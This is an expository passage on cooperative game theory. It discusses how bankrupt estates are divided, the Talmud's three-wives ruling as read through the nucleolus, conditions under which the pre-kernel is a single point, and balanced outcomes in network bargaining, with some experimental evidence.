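The worths in the estate game don't depend on any part of a claim that exceeds the estate. A creditor who claims 300 from an estate of 100 affects them no differently from one who claims 100. Curiel, Maschler and Tijs proved that a division rule can come from some solution of the estate game if and only if the division stays the same when every claim larger than the estate is reduced to the size of the estate. *On Bankruptcy Game Theoretic Interval Rules* (2013) restates this result. Proportional division can change when claims are reduced this way, so no solution of the estate game can produce it.

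Aumann defends ignoring the part of a claim that exceeds the estate on the ground that nobody can get more than there is. The opposing view is that each dollar of debt deserves the same treatment, as it gets under proportional division. Proportional division also has a practical advantage, because under the half-claims rule a creditor can gain by dividing a claim among several people. With an estate of 100, the creditor who claims 300 gets 33⅓. If three friends each hold 100 of that claim, the five creditors get 20 each, so the friends collect 60. Under proportional division, they would get 50 whether or not the claim was split. *Bankruptcy Rules for Strategic Agents* (Zumer, Segal-Halevi and Sarne, 2026) reports O'Neill's proof that, given a few standard conditions, the proportional rule is the only one under which splitting or merging claims never changes the total award.

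Zumer and colleagues found an incentive that works the other way. Suppose creditors choose how much to claim and must pay to back up their claims. Under the contested garment rule, each extra unit of claim, up to the size of the estate, brings in exactly ½. Creditors will therefore claim their true debts if a true unit costs at most ½ to prove and a false one costs at least ½ to back up. For two creditors, no other piecewise smooth rule works over such a wide range of costs, and the proportional rule can't guarantee honest claims if honest proof costs anything. With N creditors, however, Zumer and colleagues recommend a rule that switches from equal awards to equal losses at 1/N of each claim, which is a third for the three wives, so their work doesn't support the half-claims rule for larger groups.

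Most people seem to prefer proportional division. In an experiment by Herrero, Moreno-Ternero and Ponti that Thomson describes, a large majority chose it over equal awards and equal losses, though the half-claims rule was not among the options. Bosmans and Schokkaert found that people's choices were closer to proportional division when a firm had gone bankrupt, and closer to equality when a pension fund couldn't pay what it had promised.

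### What the Mishna's authors may have meant

In a recollection that Schecter quotes, Aumann says that he and Maschler first tried the Shapley value, which failed, and then spent fifteen minutes calculating the nucleolus, which matched all nine numbers. Only afterwards did they look for a simpler rationale, which is that every two wives should share as the two people with the garment do. In a passage that Elishakoff and Begin-Drolet quote, they admit that they would probably not have found one without the game theory. The historical claim is that whoever made the ruling intended this simpler rationale, not that ancient jurists sorted lists of excesses.

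Matching all nine numbers is less impressive than it sounds, because two of the three rows are easy to match. The Shapley value of the estate game also gives equal shares at 100 and half of each claim at 300, and differs from the Mishna only at 200, where it gives (33⅓, 83⅓, 83⅓). A rule proposed by Piniles, a nineteenth-century scholar, matches every row but is not the nucleolus. It makes equal awards up to half of each claim, followed by a second round of equal awards. It differs from the half-claims rule only when the estate exceeds half the total claims, and none of the Mishna's three estates does.

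Piniles' rule would divide the garment 62½ to 37½ per cent, not 75 to 25. The two passages together therefore exclude both the Shapley value and Piniles' rule, provided that one principle governs both. That assumption is open to question. Schecter finds Aumann and Maschler's solution convincing but notes that the two cases differ somewhat, since the two people holding the garment can't both be right, whereas all three wives have valid claims. Asking what a person concedes makes sense in a dispute over ownership, but a wife who collects her 100 has not conceded that the rest belongs to anyone in particular. Abraham, in *Three Holding a Cloak (Column 757)*, adds that even in a dispute over ownership, it is not obvious what each of three claimants concedes to the others, so the two-person rule has no single natural extension.

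The most serious doubt comes from the Talmud's own discussion of the ruling, the Gemara, which editors completed a few centuries later. Kollel Iyun Hadaf's *Dividing an Estate to Pay Kesuvos* explains that the sages assumed wife 1 has no claim on the second hundred, so from an estate of 200 she should get only a third of the first hundred, or 33⅓. To explain why the ruling gives her 50, they supposed special circumstances. One proposal was that wife 2 had agreed not to compete with wife 1 for the first hundred, so wife 1 shared it only with wife 3. Another was that the wives seized the estate in two parts, first 75 and then 125. Wife 1 would get 25 from the first part and another 25 from the second, a third of her remaining claim of 75.

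None of this would have been necessary if the garment principle had been the known rationale. Hai Gaon, a leading authority of about a thousand years ago, suggested a connection with the garment but later withdrew it, and Kollel Iyun Hadaf conjectures that this was the reason. Later law did not follow the ruling. Alfasi and Maimonides adopted equal awards, capped at each person's claim, so each wife gets 100 from an estate of 300. Kornfeld, in *Kesuvos 093*, calls Aumann's approach brilliant but not very convincing as law, partly because it does not fit the Gemara.

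My Jewish Learning's *Ketubot 93* replies that the special circumstances seem far-fetched beside the Mishna's simple and general wording. Aumann also claims only to identify the rule the Mishna's author had in mind, not the most reasonable one. A single principle recorded elsewhere in the same law code explains the author's rule better than a waiver that the text never mentions. Other explanations that need no waiver do worse. The tenth-century scholar Saadia Gaon, whose account appears in *Ketubot 93a-b* (2015), gave wife 1 a third of the first hundred and a sixth of the second, which makes 50. But at 300 the same method would give her 66⅔, so Saadia had to switch to proportional division there.

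Three examples can't establish that the author had a rule for all estates. The Mishna adds that partners who invest together share a profit or a loss in the same way. The half-claims rule covers a loss but not a profit, because everyone can then recover their whole investment. The garment quite likely explains the row for 200, but it is much less certain that anyone in antiquity would have divided an estate of 400 into 50, 125 and 225.

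### Collecting last or collecting first

The estate game takes a pessimistic view of what a coalition can get, because it lets everyone else collect first. An optimistic version lets the coalition collect first:

w(S) = min { E, d(S) }.

In *Optimistic and pessimistic approaches for cooperative games*, Atay and Trudeau (2024) observe that the pessimistic view often corresponds to a coalition choosing after the other players, and the optimistic view to choosing before them. Driessen (1998) analysed the optimistic version in *The greedy bankruptcy game*. A coalition's optimistic worth is also its blocking power in the pessimistic game, and Sudhölter's modified nucleolus takes this blocking power into account.

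Funaki and Meinhardt, in *A Note on the Pre-Kernel and Pre-Nucleolus for Bankruptcy Games*, showed that the pessimistic and optimistic games have different pre-nucleoli, although many game theorists had believed they were the same. With claims of 60, 80 and 120 on an estate of 150, the pre-nucleolus is (30, 40, 80) for the pessimistic game and (42½, 42½, 65) for the optimistic one.

For the three wives, the optimistic game gives the Mishna's figures at 100 and 300, but at 200 it gives (0, 100, 100). Wife 2 can take all 200 if she collects first, and so can wives 1 and 3 together if they do. The excesses of these two coalitions always add up to 200, so the larger is at least 100, and it equals 100 only if wife 2 gets 100. The same argument applies to wife 3, so minimizing the largest excess leaves nothing for wife 1. The match with the Talmud at 200, the only row that is hard to match, therefore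 depends on the pessimistic definition.

A good reason to prefer the pessimistic game is that optimistic worths count the same money several times. The wives' individual optimistic worths add up to 500, although there is only 200 to divide. A coalition whose complaint is based on its optimistic worth is complaining that it was not paid first. Its pessimistic worth is the part of the estate that nobody outside the coalition claims, and it can more reasonably feel entitled to that amount.

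But with two creditors, this worth is exactly what the other creditor concedes. The idea behind the contested garment rule is therefore built into the estate game, so the theorem can't independently support it. The optimistic game also leads to the contested garment rule with two creditors, so the choice between the definitions matters only with three or more. Someone who wants every pair of creditors to follow that rule doesn't need to choose, because the first step of the proof and Kaminski's glasses lead to the same division without using worths.

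## Games in which the pre-kernel is only the pre-nucleolus

Only one division of a bankrupt estate balances the claims of every two creditors. In such games, anyone who accepts balance between pairs must also accept the pre-nucleolus, even if they see no reason to put the largest complaint first. This argument for the pre-nucleolus does not apply to the two-by-two market, where a range of divisions balances every pair.

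The pre-kernel always contains the pre-nucleolus, so if the pre-kernel has only one point, that point is the pre-nucleolus. A nonempty core also contains the pre-nucleolus. So if the core and the pre-kernel have exactly one point in common, that point is the pre-nucleolus, even if the pre-kernel has other points outside the core.

For example, suppose two teams of three players earn 6 if all six work together. A smaller coalition earns 3 if it has at least three members and includes someone from each team, and otherwise it earns nothing. Suppose also that each member of one team gets a and each member of the other gets 2 − a, with a between 0 and 1. A low-paid player's best coalition without a given high-paid player adds another low-paid player and another high-paid player. These three could earn 3 and currently get 2 + a, so their excess is 1 − a. A high-paid player gets the same excess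 by joining two low-paid players, so all these divisions are in the pre-kernel. The core contains only the division that gives everyone 1, because any mixed group of three and the three players it leaves out must each get exactly 3 in total, and this division is the pre-nucleolus.

Meinhardt describes an algorithm by Faigle and colleagues for games whose core and pre-kernel intersect in a single point. When the core is empty, the same reasoning works with the least core, which always contains the pre-nucleolus.

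### Three players

The pre-kernel of every three-player game is a single point. The proof uses two ideas that also work for convex games.

A coalition is *top* at a given division if it has the largest excess of any coalition other than N and the empty set. Suppose the division is in the pre-kernel and some top coalition contains player i but not player j. Then i's surplus over j is this largest excess. Since j's surplus over i is the same, some top coalition contains j but not i.

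With three players, suppose {1} is top. Some top coalition then contains player 2 but not player 1, so {2} or {2, 3} is top. Likewise, {3} or {2, 3} is top. So either {2, 3} is top, or all three single players are. If no single player is top, some pair is, and by the same reasoning all three pairs are. The top coalitions therefore include a single player and the pair formed by the other two, all three single players, or all three pairs.

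In each of these families every player belongs to the same number of coalitions. The family's total payoff is therefore the same at every pre-imputation, and so is its average excess. Let x and y be in the pre-kernel, and take the family of top coalitions at x. Its average excess equals the largest excess at x. The average is the same at y, so the largest excess at y is at least as large as at x. Exchanging x and y shows that the two largest excesses are equal. Every coalition in the family must then have this excess at y, so each gets the same total payoff at x and y.

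If the family consists of the three single players or the three pairs, these totals determine every payoff. If it consists of {1} and {2, 3}, the totals determine player 1's payoff and the sum that players 2 and 3 share. The outside options of players 2 and 3 depend only on player 1's payoff, so only one division of that sum gives both players the same gain or loss relative to their outside options.

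### Convex games

Maschler, Peleg and Shapley proved in 1972 that the kernel of a convex game contains only the nucleolus. Convex games are zero-monotonic, so their pre-kernel likewise contains only the pre-nucleolus. Maschler and colleagues had already shown in 1967 that the kernel of a convex game lies in the core and away from the core's edges. In *The coincidence of the kernel and nucleolus of a convex game*, Arín and Katsev (2013) call the 1972 proof "quite long and complex" and give a shorter one. The proof below follows theirs, with one step changed.

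#### Finding a partition among the top coalitions

For any division x, convexity implies

e(S, x) + e(T, x) ≤ e(S ∪ T, x) + e(S ∩ T, x),

because the payoffs on the two sides add up to the same amount. Suppose S and T are top coalitions that overlap and together leave someone out. Neither term on the right can exceed the largest excess, so both must equal it. The union and the intersection are therefore top coalitions too.

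Let x be in the pre-kernel, and choose a top coalition S that is not contained in a larger top coalition. If another top coalition T is not inside S, then either T shares no players with S, or S and T together include all the players. Otherwise S ∪ T would be a larger top coalition.

Suppose first that some top coalition has no member in common with S. Among all such coalitions, take those that are not part of a larger one. No two of them overlap, since their union would be larger and still have no member in S. They also include everyone outside S. Suppose they missed a player j outside S, and let i be a member of one of them. Some top coalition T contains j but not i. Since S and T together leave out i, T has no member in S, so one of the chosen coalitions contains T and therefore j. Together with S, the chosen coalitions form a partition of the players.

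Now suppose that every top coalition shares a member with S. Then any top coalition that is not inside S contains everyone outside S. Among these coalitions, take those that contain no smaller one. No player is missing from two of them, since otherwise the intersection of those two would be a smaller such coalition. Each player i in S is missing from at least one, because some top coalition contains a player outside S but not i. So each player is missing from exactly one coalition in the family made up of S and the chosen coalitions. Iñarra and colleagues call such a family an *antipartition*, because the complements of its coalitions form a partition. The three pairs in a three-player game are an example.

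Arín and Katsev choose the largest coalitions in this second case instead of the smallest. Choosing the largest can fail, because they may all contain the same player of S.

#### Fixing the totals

In a partition every player belongs to one coalition, and in an antipartition with m coalitions every player belongs to m − 1. The averaging argument for three players therefore applies again. The largest excess is the same at every pre-kernel point. For a partition with m coalitions it is

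(∑ v(S) − v(N)) / m,

and for an antipartition it is

(∑ v(S) − (m − 1) v(N)) / m.

In the three-city game, the second formula gives each pair the excess of −43⅓ found earlier.

If x and y are both in the pre-kernel, each coalition in the family gets the same total at x as at y. The family is also balanced. A convex game has a non-empty core, so the average excess of a balanced family can't be positive. Every pre-kernel point is therefore in the core.

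#### Passing to a smaller game

Let S be a coalition in the family, and consider its reduced game at x. A smaller coalition T inside S can hire any group Q of outsiders at their current pay. By convexity,

e(T ∪ Q, x) + e(S, x) ≤ e(S ∪ Q, x) + e(T, x).

If Q leaves out at least one outsider, e(S ∪ Q, x) is no larger than e(S, x), because S is a top coalition. Then e(T ∪ Q, x) is no larger than e(T, x), so T gains nothing by hiring only some of the outsiders. It does best by hiring all of them or none, and its worth in the reduced game is

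max { v(T), v(T ∪ (N \ S)) − x(N \ S) }.

This depends on the outsiders' total payoff, but not on how they divide it. Their total is the same at x and y, so both give the same reduced game.

The reduced game is also convex. Suppose coalitions A and B inside S do best by joining with the sets of outsiders Q_A and Q_B, who receive their payoffs under x. If A ∪ B joins with Q_A ∪ Q_B, and A ∩ B joins with Q_A ∩ Q_B, the total payoff to outsiders is the same. Applying the original game's convexity to A ∪ Q_A and B ∪ Q_B then shows that A ∪ B and A ∩ B can together earn at least as much as A and B. If A and B are disjoint or their union is S, the inequality still holds because x is in the core.

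By the reduced game property, the payoffs of S at x and at y are both in the pre-kernel of this smaller convex game. If the theorem holds for games with fewer players, each member of S gets the same payoff at x and y. Every player belongs to some coalition in the family, so x = y. The theorem holds for one player, so by induction it holds for any number.

A five-player example from Iñarra and colleagues illustrates the steps. All five players together earn 8, any four earn 4, and {1, 2, 3} also earns 4. Any other coalition earns 1 if it contains both 1 and 2 or both 4 and 5, and otherwise nothing. (The original lists {1, 2, 5} as earning nothing, but the game would then not be convex.) The top coalitions are {1, 2, 3}, {4} and {5}, which form a partition, so each has an excess of (4 − 8)/3 = −1⅓. Players 4 and 5 therefore get 1⅓ each, and the other three share 5⅓. In the reduced game for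 those three, any two can join with 4 and 5 to earn 4, give them 2⅔ and keep 1⅓, while a single player is worth nothing. The top coalitions are now the three single players, who get 1⁷⁄₉ each.

The theorem does not cover the Shapley value. As *On Bargaining Sets of Convex NTU Games* recalls, the Shapley value of a convex game is in the core, but it usually differs from the pre-nucleolus. In the three-city game, the Shapley value is (65, 75, 80) and the pre-nucleolus is (56⅔, 76⅔, 86⅔).

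#### Why the market is different

The two-by-two market and the games played by smaller groups of its traders are all superadditive and have non-empty cores. The market's pre-kernel is a segment, so these properties do not guarantee that the pre-kernel is a single point.

The market isn't convex, because seller 1 adds 1 to buyer 3 alone but adds nothing once seller 2 is also there. Part of the proof still works, since the top coalitions include the partition {1, 3} and {2, 4}, and each pair must get exactly 1. The proof fails in the reduced game, where seller 1 does best by joining with buyer 4 and leaving out seller 2. If each buyer gets 1 − a, seller 1 keeps a, so seller 1's worth in the reduced game is a, which varies across the pre-kernel. Each pre-kernel point therefore has its own reduced game, which is consistent with the payoffs used to define it.

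### Other classes

#### Almost-convex games

A game is *almost-convex* if the game played by every coalition smaller than N is convex. The game with 6 to divide is almost-convex but not convex. Each game between two of its players is convex, but v(12) + v(13) = 7 is greater than v(N) + v(1) = 6. Meinhardt credits Getán and co-authors (2012) with proving that the kernel and the nucleolus coincide in every zero-monotonic almost-convex game.

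When the core is not empty, the proof for convex games also covers almost-convex games. The union of any two coalitions compared in the proof leaves out at least one player, so convexity within smaller groups is sufficient. The reduced game is again almost-convex, and its core is not empty. When the core is empty, the worths of two disjoint coalitions in the reduced game may both include a profit from hiring the same outsiders. The reduced game may then not be almost-convex, so the result of Getán and co-authors needs another argument. That result covers, for example, the game with 42 to divide.

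*The bargaining set for almost-convex games* (Getán Oliván, 2015) extends to this class another theorem about convex games, that the bargaining set equals the core. This equality requires a non-empty core. In the game with 42 to divide, the core is empty but the bargaining set contains (4, 14, 24).

#### Games with one indispensable player

In a *veto-rich* game, no coalition earns anything without one particular player. Feltkamp and Arin (1997), in *The Nucleolus and Kernel of Veto-Rich Transferable Utility Games*, showed that the nucleolus is the only point in the kernel of such a game. The glove game is veto-rich because nobody can sell a pair without player 3.

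There is a short proof if we also assume that no player lowers a coalition's earnings by joining. The game is then zero-monotonic, so nobody gets less than 0 in the pre-kernel. A player i other than p earns nothing without p, so i's best coalition against p is {i}, with an excess of −x_i. The balance condition is therefore

x_i = min { x(S) − v(S) : S contains p but not i }.

In other words, player i gets exactly as much as p and the best partners other than i would lose in total by leaving.

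Suppose two different divisions, x and y, satisfy this condition for every i. They have the same total, so some player other than p gets different amounts. Among all such players, let i be the one with the smallest payoff at either division, and suppose that payoff is x_i. Let S be a coalition that gives the minimum for i at x. Since y_i is larger than x_i, the condition at y implies that S gets more at y than at x. The players outside S therefore get less in total at y. Player i is one of them and gets more, so some other player k outside S gets less. Since S contains p and not k, x_k is at most x_i. Then y_k is less than x_i, which contradicts the choice of i, so x and y can't be different.

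Without the extra assumption, the theorem still holds for the kernel, but the kernel and the pre-kernel may differ. For example, player 2 is indispensable in the earlier game in which players 2 and 3 earn 3 together and every other coalition earns 0, and the two sets differ there.

#### Games on a tree

Iñarra and colleagues also report a result by Potters and Reijnierse (1995) on games in which players can cooperate only along the links of a *tree*, a network with exactly one path between any two players. A coalition earns the sum of what its connected parts earn. In these games, too, the kernel contains only the nucleolus.

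The two-by-two market becomes such a game if seller 2 and buyer 4 can't trade with each other. The possible trades then form a chain from seller 2 to buyer 3 to seller 1 to buyer 4. The pre-kernel shrinks from a segment to a single point, at which the two traders in the middle get ⅔ each and the two at the ends get ⅓ each. When all four trades are possible, they form a circle and the theorem doesn't apply.

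#### Average-convex games

A game is *average-convex* if, for any coalition S inside a larger coalition T, the individual contributions of S's members to T sum to at least as much as their individual contributions to S. A single member may add less to T than to S if other members of S make up for it. The core of such a game is still non-empty.

It seems to be an open question whether the pre-kernel of every average-convex game is a single point. Meinhardt wrote in 2018 that there was only some evidence that it is, and Meinhardt's January 2026 paper lists three-player, convex, veto-rich and almost-convex games among the classes with a single-point pre-kernel, but not average-convex games. The proof for convex games doesn't carry over, because average convexity doesn't guarantee that the union and intersection of two overlapping top coalitions are also top coalitions.

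One of Meinhardt's examples is a four-player game that is average-convex but not convex. All four players together earn 16, and the coalitions {1, 2, 3}, {1, 2, 4} and {1, 3, 4} earn 8 each. The pairs {1, 2}, {1, 3} and {1, 4} earn 5⅓, 4 and 1, and every other coalition earns nothing. The only pre-kernel point is (4⁸⁄₉, 4, 3⁵⁄₉, 3⁵⁄₉). But every coalition without player 1 earns nothing, so this uniqueness already follows from the theorem on veto-rich games, and the example is no evidence about average-convex games in general.

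### Building new games from an old one

Meinhardt (2018) starts from one game whose pre-kernel is a single point and changes the coalitions' worths in ways that keep this point balanced.

In the four-player example, player 2's best coalition against player 1 is {2}, and player 1's best coalition against player 2 is {1, 3, 4}. Both have an excess of −4. For every other pair of players, the best coalitions are two of {3}, {4} and {1, 2}, each with an excess of −3⁵⁄₉. So the point stays balanced if the worths of {2} and {1, 3, 4} change by the same amount, those of {3}, {4} and {1, 2} change by the same amount, and v(N) stays fixed. The other worths can change freely as long as none of those coalitions becomes better for one player against another than the current best. The game has 15 worths and these conditions give four equations, so there are 11 independent directions of change. Meinhardt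 lists one game for each. None of the eleven is average-convex, and only two are zero-monotonic.

The method's *interior condition* requires the pre-kernel point to lie in the interior of its region, the set of payoff vectors at which the same coalitions support each player's claims. A small move in any direction then leaves the supporting coalitions unchanged, and each player has only one best coalition against each rival. If two coalitions tie, a tiny change in payoffs or worths can put either one ahead. Meinhardt thinks that points on the boundary of their region probably can't be reproduced by this method.

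Under this condition, by Meinhardt's theorem, the old point is the only pre-kernel point of each new game. For small enough changes, this follows from continuity. If arbitrarily small changes could produce a second pre-kernel point, these second points would have to approach a pre-kernel point of the original game as the changes shrink to zero, and the original game has only one. Near that point the supporting coalitions are the same as before, so the balance conditions are the same linear equations. These have only one solution, so there can't be a second point once the changes are small enough.

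Meinhardt's theorem also allows larger changes, up to an explicit bound, but it can fail for them. One example modifies the earlier game with two teams of four, in which all eight players together earn 16. A smaller coalition now earns 3.9 instead of 5 if it has at least three members of one team and at least one of the other. The only pre-kernel point now gives each player 2. At this point, each player's best coalition against any other player is the one-player coalition, with an excess of −2, and the next-best coalitions have an excess of −4. The interior condition holds, and Meinhardt's formula allows each worth to change by up to about 0.86.

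If 3.9 is raised to 4.1, the equal division is still balanced, but so is the division that gives one team nothing and each member of the other team 4. A player with nothing can form a coalition with two teammates and one player with 4. The coalition could earn 4.1 and currently gets 4, so its excess is 0.1. A player with 4 can reach the same excess by joining three players with nothing. The new game therefore has at least two pre-kernel points.

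So for larger changes, the method guarantees that the old point stays in the pre-kernel, but whether it is still the only point has to be checked separately. Small changes are enough to show that single-point pre-kernels occur outside all the classes above. In Meinhardt's four-player example, lowering the worth of {2, 3} slightly below 0 leaves the pre-kernel unchanged, but the game is no longer zero-monotonic, average-convex or veto-rich. It is not almost-convex before or after the change.

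## Bargaining in markets and through sequences of offers

With two players, both the pre-kernel and the pre-nucleolus give each player what they could earn alone plus half of the gain from cooperating. John Nash arrived at the same division in 1950 without using excesses. He looked for a rule that wastes nothing, treats identical players identically, does not depend on the unit or zero point of either player's utility, and keeps its choice when other possible agreements become unavailable. Serrano (2004) explains in *Fifty Years of the Nash Program, 1953-2003* that only one rule meets all four conditions, and it chooses the agreement that maximizes the product of the two players' gains over disagreement.

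When utility is transferable, the two gains add up to a fixed amount, so their product is largest when they are equal. Suppose two people can earn 100 together, while the first could earn 20 alone and the second nothing. The division (60, 40) gives each a gain of 40, for a product of 1,600, while (70, 30) gives gains of 50 and 30, for a product of 1,500.

In a market, what a player would get without a particular partner depends on the other traders, so the market determines the disagreement payoffs.

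### One seller and two buyers

Suppose a seller has one item, worth nothing to the seller, 1 to buyer A and 0.6 to buyer B. The seller can earn 1 together with buyer A, or 0.6 together with buyer B. All three together can still earn only 1, because there is only one item to sell. The buyers can earn nothing without the seller.

If talks with buyer A fail, the seller can turn to buyer B, who would pay up to 0.6. Buyer A has no other seller to turn to. The seller's outside option is therefore 0.6 and buyer A's is 0. The seller and buyer A split the remaining 0.4 equally, so the seller gets 0.8, buyer A gets 0.2 and buyer B gets nothing.

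| Players | Best coalition for the first | Best coalition for the second |
|---|---|---|
| Seller and A | {seller, B}: 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2 | {A}: 0 − 0.2 = −0.2 |
| Seller and B | {seller, A}: 1 − 1 = 0 | {B}: 0 − 0 = 0 |
| A and B | {seller, A}: 1 − 1 = 0 | {B}: 0 − 0 = 0 |

The division (0.8, 0.2, 0) is therefore in the pre-kernel. A three-player game has only one pre-kernel point, so it is also the pre-nucleolus.

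In the core, the price can be anything from 0.6 to 1. Below 0.6, buyer B would outbid buyer A, and above 1, buyer A would not buy. The pre-kernel sets the price at the midpoint, 0.8. If buyer B valued the item at t instead of 0.6, the price would be (1 + t)/2. Without buyer B it would be ½, and if both buyers valued the item at 1, the seller would get everything, as the owner of the scarce glove does. Buyer B affects the price but earns nothing in the pre-kernel, whereas the Shapley value gives the seller 0.6, buyer A 0.3, and buyer B 0.1 for providing competition.

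### Contracts on a network

The same reasoning applies to any network in which a link between two people means they could sign a contract of known value. Suppose first that each person can sign only one contract. An outcome is a set of contracts and a division of each contract's value, and anyone without a contract gets nothing.

A person's *outside option* is the most they could keep by contracting with someone other than their current partner. If a contract between i and k is worth w_ik and k now gets x_k, then i must offer k at least x_k and can keep at most w_ik − x_k. The outside option is the largest of these amounts, or 0 if none is positive. An outcome is *stable* if everyone gets at least their outside option. A stable outcome is *balanced* if the two parties to every contract gain equally over their outside options.

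Rochford studied this kind of pairwise bargaining in two-sided markets in 1984. Kleinberg and Tardos studied it on general networks in 2008 and proved that a network with a stable outcome always has a balanced one.

Consider four people in a line, where any two neighbours can sign a contract worth 1. The person at each end signs with the neighbour. Let m be the payoff of each person in the middle, so that the people at the ends get 1 − m. Someone in the middle could lure away the other middle person for m and keep 1 − m. The people at the ends have nobody else to turn to. Balance then requires

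m − (1 − m) = (1 − m) − 0,

so m = ⅔. The contract between the two middle people is never signed, but its availability doubles their payoffs relative to those at the ends.

### When balanced contracts match the pre-kernel

Checking whether a network outcome is balanced means looking at each contract and a few alternatives to it, while the pre-kernel involves every coalition. Bateni and colleagues proved that the two conditions agree in markets with two sides, such as firms and workers, where each worker can sign only one contract and each firm can sign several, up to its own limit. The worth of a coalition is the most its members can earn from contracts with each other.

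In these markets, a division of v(N) comes from a stable outcome exactly when it is in the core, and from a stable and balanced outcome exactly when it is in both the core and the pre-kernel. The same holds in any network where each player can sign only one contract, even if the network is not two-sided.

The theorem requires the core as well as the pre-kernel. Suppose any two of three people can sign a contract worth 1, and each person can sign only one. The pre-kernel gives everyone ⅓. But whichever two people sign, the third gets nothing, so no outcome gives everyone ⅓. The third person can also offer one of the two a better deal, so no outcome is stable.

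#### The idea of the proof

Suppose everyone can sign only one contract, and take a division in the core. The coalition that gives i the maximum surplus over j earns its worth from contracts between pairs of its members. In the core, no pair gets less than it could earn together, so removing any pair that doesn't include i can't lower the excess. Removing people without a contract can't lower it either. We therefore only need to consider i alone and i with one new partner. If i and j have a contract, the best of these coalitions gives

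s_ij(x) = (i's outside option) − x_i.

Setting s_ij equal to s_ji is then the same as requiring i and j to gain equally over their outside options.

In the core, if i and j don't have a contract with each other, both surpluses are 0. No coalition has a positive excess, so it is enough to find, for each of the two players, a coalition that excludes the other and has excess 0. A player with a contract can form one with their partner, since the pair gets exactly what it earns, and a player without a contract gets 0 and can form one alone.

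When firms can sign several contracts, the best coalition for a firm against one of its workers consists of the firm, its other workers and possibly a replacement. Suppose a firm has two jobs and three workers are available, whose work is worth 5, 4 and 2. The firm hires the first two. The third worker is unemployed, would work for almost nothing and could replace either of them, so the firm's outside option in each contract is 2. The workers' outside options are 0. The firm therefore keeps 3.5 of the 5 and 3 of the 4, and the workers get 1.5, 1 and 0.

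The pre-kernel gives the same answer. The firm can cite its coalition with the other two workers against the first worker. That coalition can earn 6 by itself and receives 7.5, so its excess is −1.5, the same as that of the first worker alone. No coalition earns anything without the firm, so this is the only pre-kernel point and also the pre-nucleolus.

#### When both sides can sign several contracts

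The theorem fails if people on both sides can sign several contracts. In a network, two people can each cancel one contract, sign a new one with each other and keep all their other contracts. In the cooperative game, a coalition that leaves loses every contract with people outside it. If each worker has only one contract, a firm can avoid this loss by bringing its other workers along. But if those workers also have contracts with other firms, the coalition has to bring in those firms too, then their workers, and so on.

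This makes it harder for a coalition to object to a division than for two people to break a set of contracts. Bateni and colleagues give an example with eight people who can each sign two contracts, each worth 1. One core division pays some of them only 0.8 in total. Two such people on opposite sides could each drop a contract that pays less than ½ and sign with each other, so this core division does not come from a stable outcome.

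Farczadi, Georgiou and Könemann (2013), in *Network bargaining with general capacities*, found a division that is in both the core and the pre-kernel but does not come from any balanced outcome. Six people, numbered 1 to 6, sit in a circle and can each sign up to two contracts. The contracts between neighbours are worth 10, 20, 30, 10, 20 and 30, starting with the one between 1 and 2 and ending with the one between 6 and 1. Persons 2 and 5 can also sign a contract worth 10. Signing all six contracts around the circle gives the highest total, 120, and the division pays each person 20.

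Persons 3 and 4 have no possible partners besides their neighbours, so balance requires them to split their 30 equally. Person 3 then needs another 5 from the contract with person 2, which leaves 15 for person 2. Person 2 gets the other 5 from the contract with person 1. By symmetry, person 5 also has a contract that pays only 5, so person 2 could lure person 5 away and keep 5 of the 10 they would share. Person 2's outside option is therefore 5, so person 2 gains 10 from the contract with person 3, who gains only 5. The network does have a balanced outcome, but it pays 23⅓ to persons 3 and 6 and 18⅓ to everyone else.

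Farczadi and colleagues also found conditions under which the theorem still holds. The signed contracts must not form a cycle. Also, if u would drop partner v to sign with v′, and v′ would drop u′ in turn, then no chain of existing contracts may connect v to v′, or connect u to u′ without passing through v′. Even where these conditions fail, a network has a balanced outcome whenever it has a stable one.

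### Choosing among balanced outcomes

The two-by-two market has a range of balanced outcomes, even though everyone can sign only one contract. Suppose each seller gets a and each buyer gets 1 − a. A seller can offer the other buyer 1 − a and keep a, so the seller's outside option is a. By the same reasoning, a buyer's is 1 − a. Everyone gets exactly their outside option, which leaves no gain to split. If a rises, the sellers' outside options rise with it, so the new outcome is also balanced. In the line of four people, by contrast, those at the ends have an outside option of 0 whatever anyone else earns, and this fixes the terms of both contracts.

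Bateni and colleagues propose choosing the nucleolus. It is a single point and gives people with identical opportunities the same payoff. Whenever a stable outcome exists, the nucleolus lies in both the core and the pre-kernel, so it is balanced. This gives a short proof of Kleinberg and Tardos's existence theorem.

The nucleolus's uniqueness and symmetry are good reasons to recommend it, but they don't explain why bargainers would reach it. At a = 0.2, the nucleolus favours the sellers because a seller who stopped trading would lose only 0.2, while a buyer would lose 0.8. But a trader in a dispute with one partner wouldn't have to stop trading, since they could switch to someone else at the going terms. Comparing these losses makes sense if all the sellers bargain with all the buyers, but the definition of balance describes separate negotiations between pairs.

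### Evidence from the laboratory

To support the equal split, Bateni and colleagues cite an experiment by Charness, Corominas-Bosch and Frechette (2005), *Bargaining and Network Structure*. Its 105 participants, recruited in Barcelona, took part in 15 sessions of seven people each. Sellers offered to divide 2,500 pesetas with the buyers they were linked to, and each buyer could accept one offer. Anyone without an agreement went on to another round, in which the buyers made the offers and the amount was 100 pesetas smaller. There were at most six rounds, and anyone left without a partner got 200 pesetas. Each session repeated this bargaining about ten times, with people changing positions in between, and one randomly chosen repetition determined their pay.

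At first, the seven people were in two separate networks. In one, a single buyer could trade with either of two sellers. The other had two sellers and two buyers, with either all four possible links or only three, which formed a line.

The experiment tested a model by Corominas-Bosch, not the nucleolus. The model predicts that the short side of a competitive market gets all the gain and that people in an evenly matched network split it almost equally, with a small advantage for whoever offers first. The table compares the model's predictions and the pre-nucleolus with the average payoffs in the first four repetitions. The averages include only agreements reached in the first round, which made up three-quarters of all possible trades.

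| Position | Pre-nucleolus | Corominas-Bosch's model | Range of averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer with two sellers | 2,300 | 2,300 | 1,403 to 1,569 |
| Each of those sellers | 200 | 200 | 434 to 819 |
| Anyone in the two-by-two market | 1,250 | 1,300 for sellers, 1,200 for buyers | 1,229 to 1,265 |
| Middle of the line | 1,600 | 1,300 for the seller, 1,200 for the buyer | 1,261 to 1,333 |
| Ends of the line | 900 | 1,300 for the seller, 1,200 for the buyer | 1,082 to 1,122 |

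In the two-by-two market, the averages are very close to an equal split, although any division from (200, 200, 2,300, 2,300) to (2,300, 2,300, 200, 200) would have been balanced. This is weak evidence for the nucleolus in particular, because any rule that treats the four people alike predicts 1,250 each, as does a preference for equal shares. Corominas-Bosch's model also predicts shares within 50 of 1,250.

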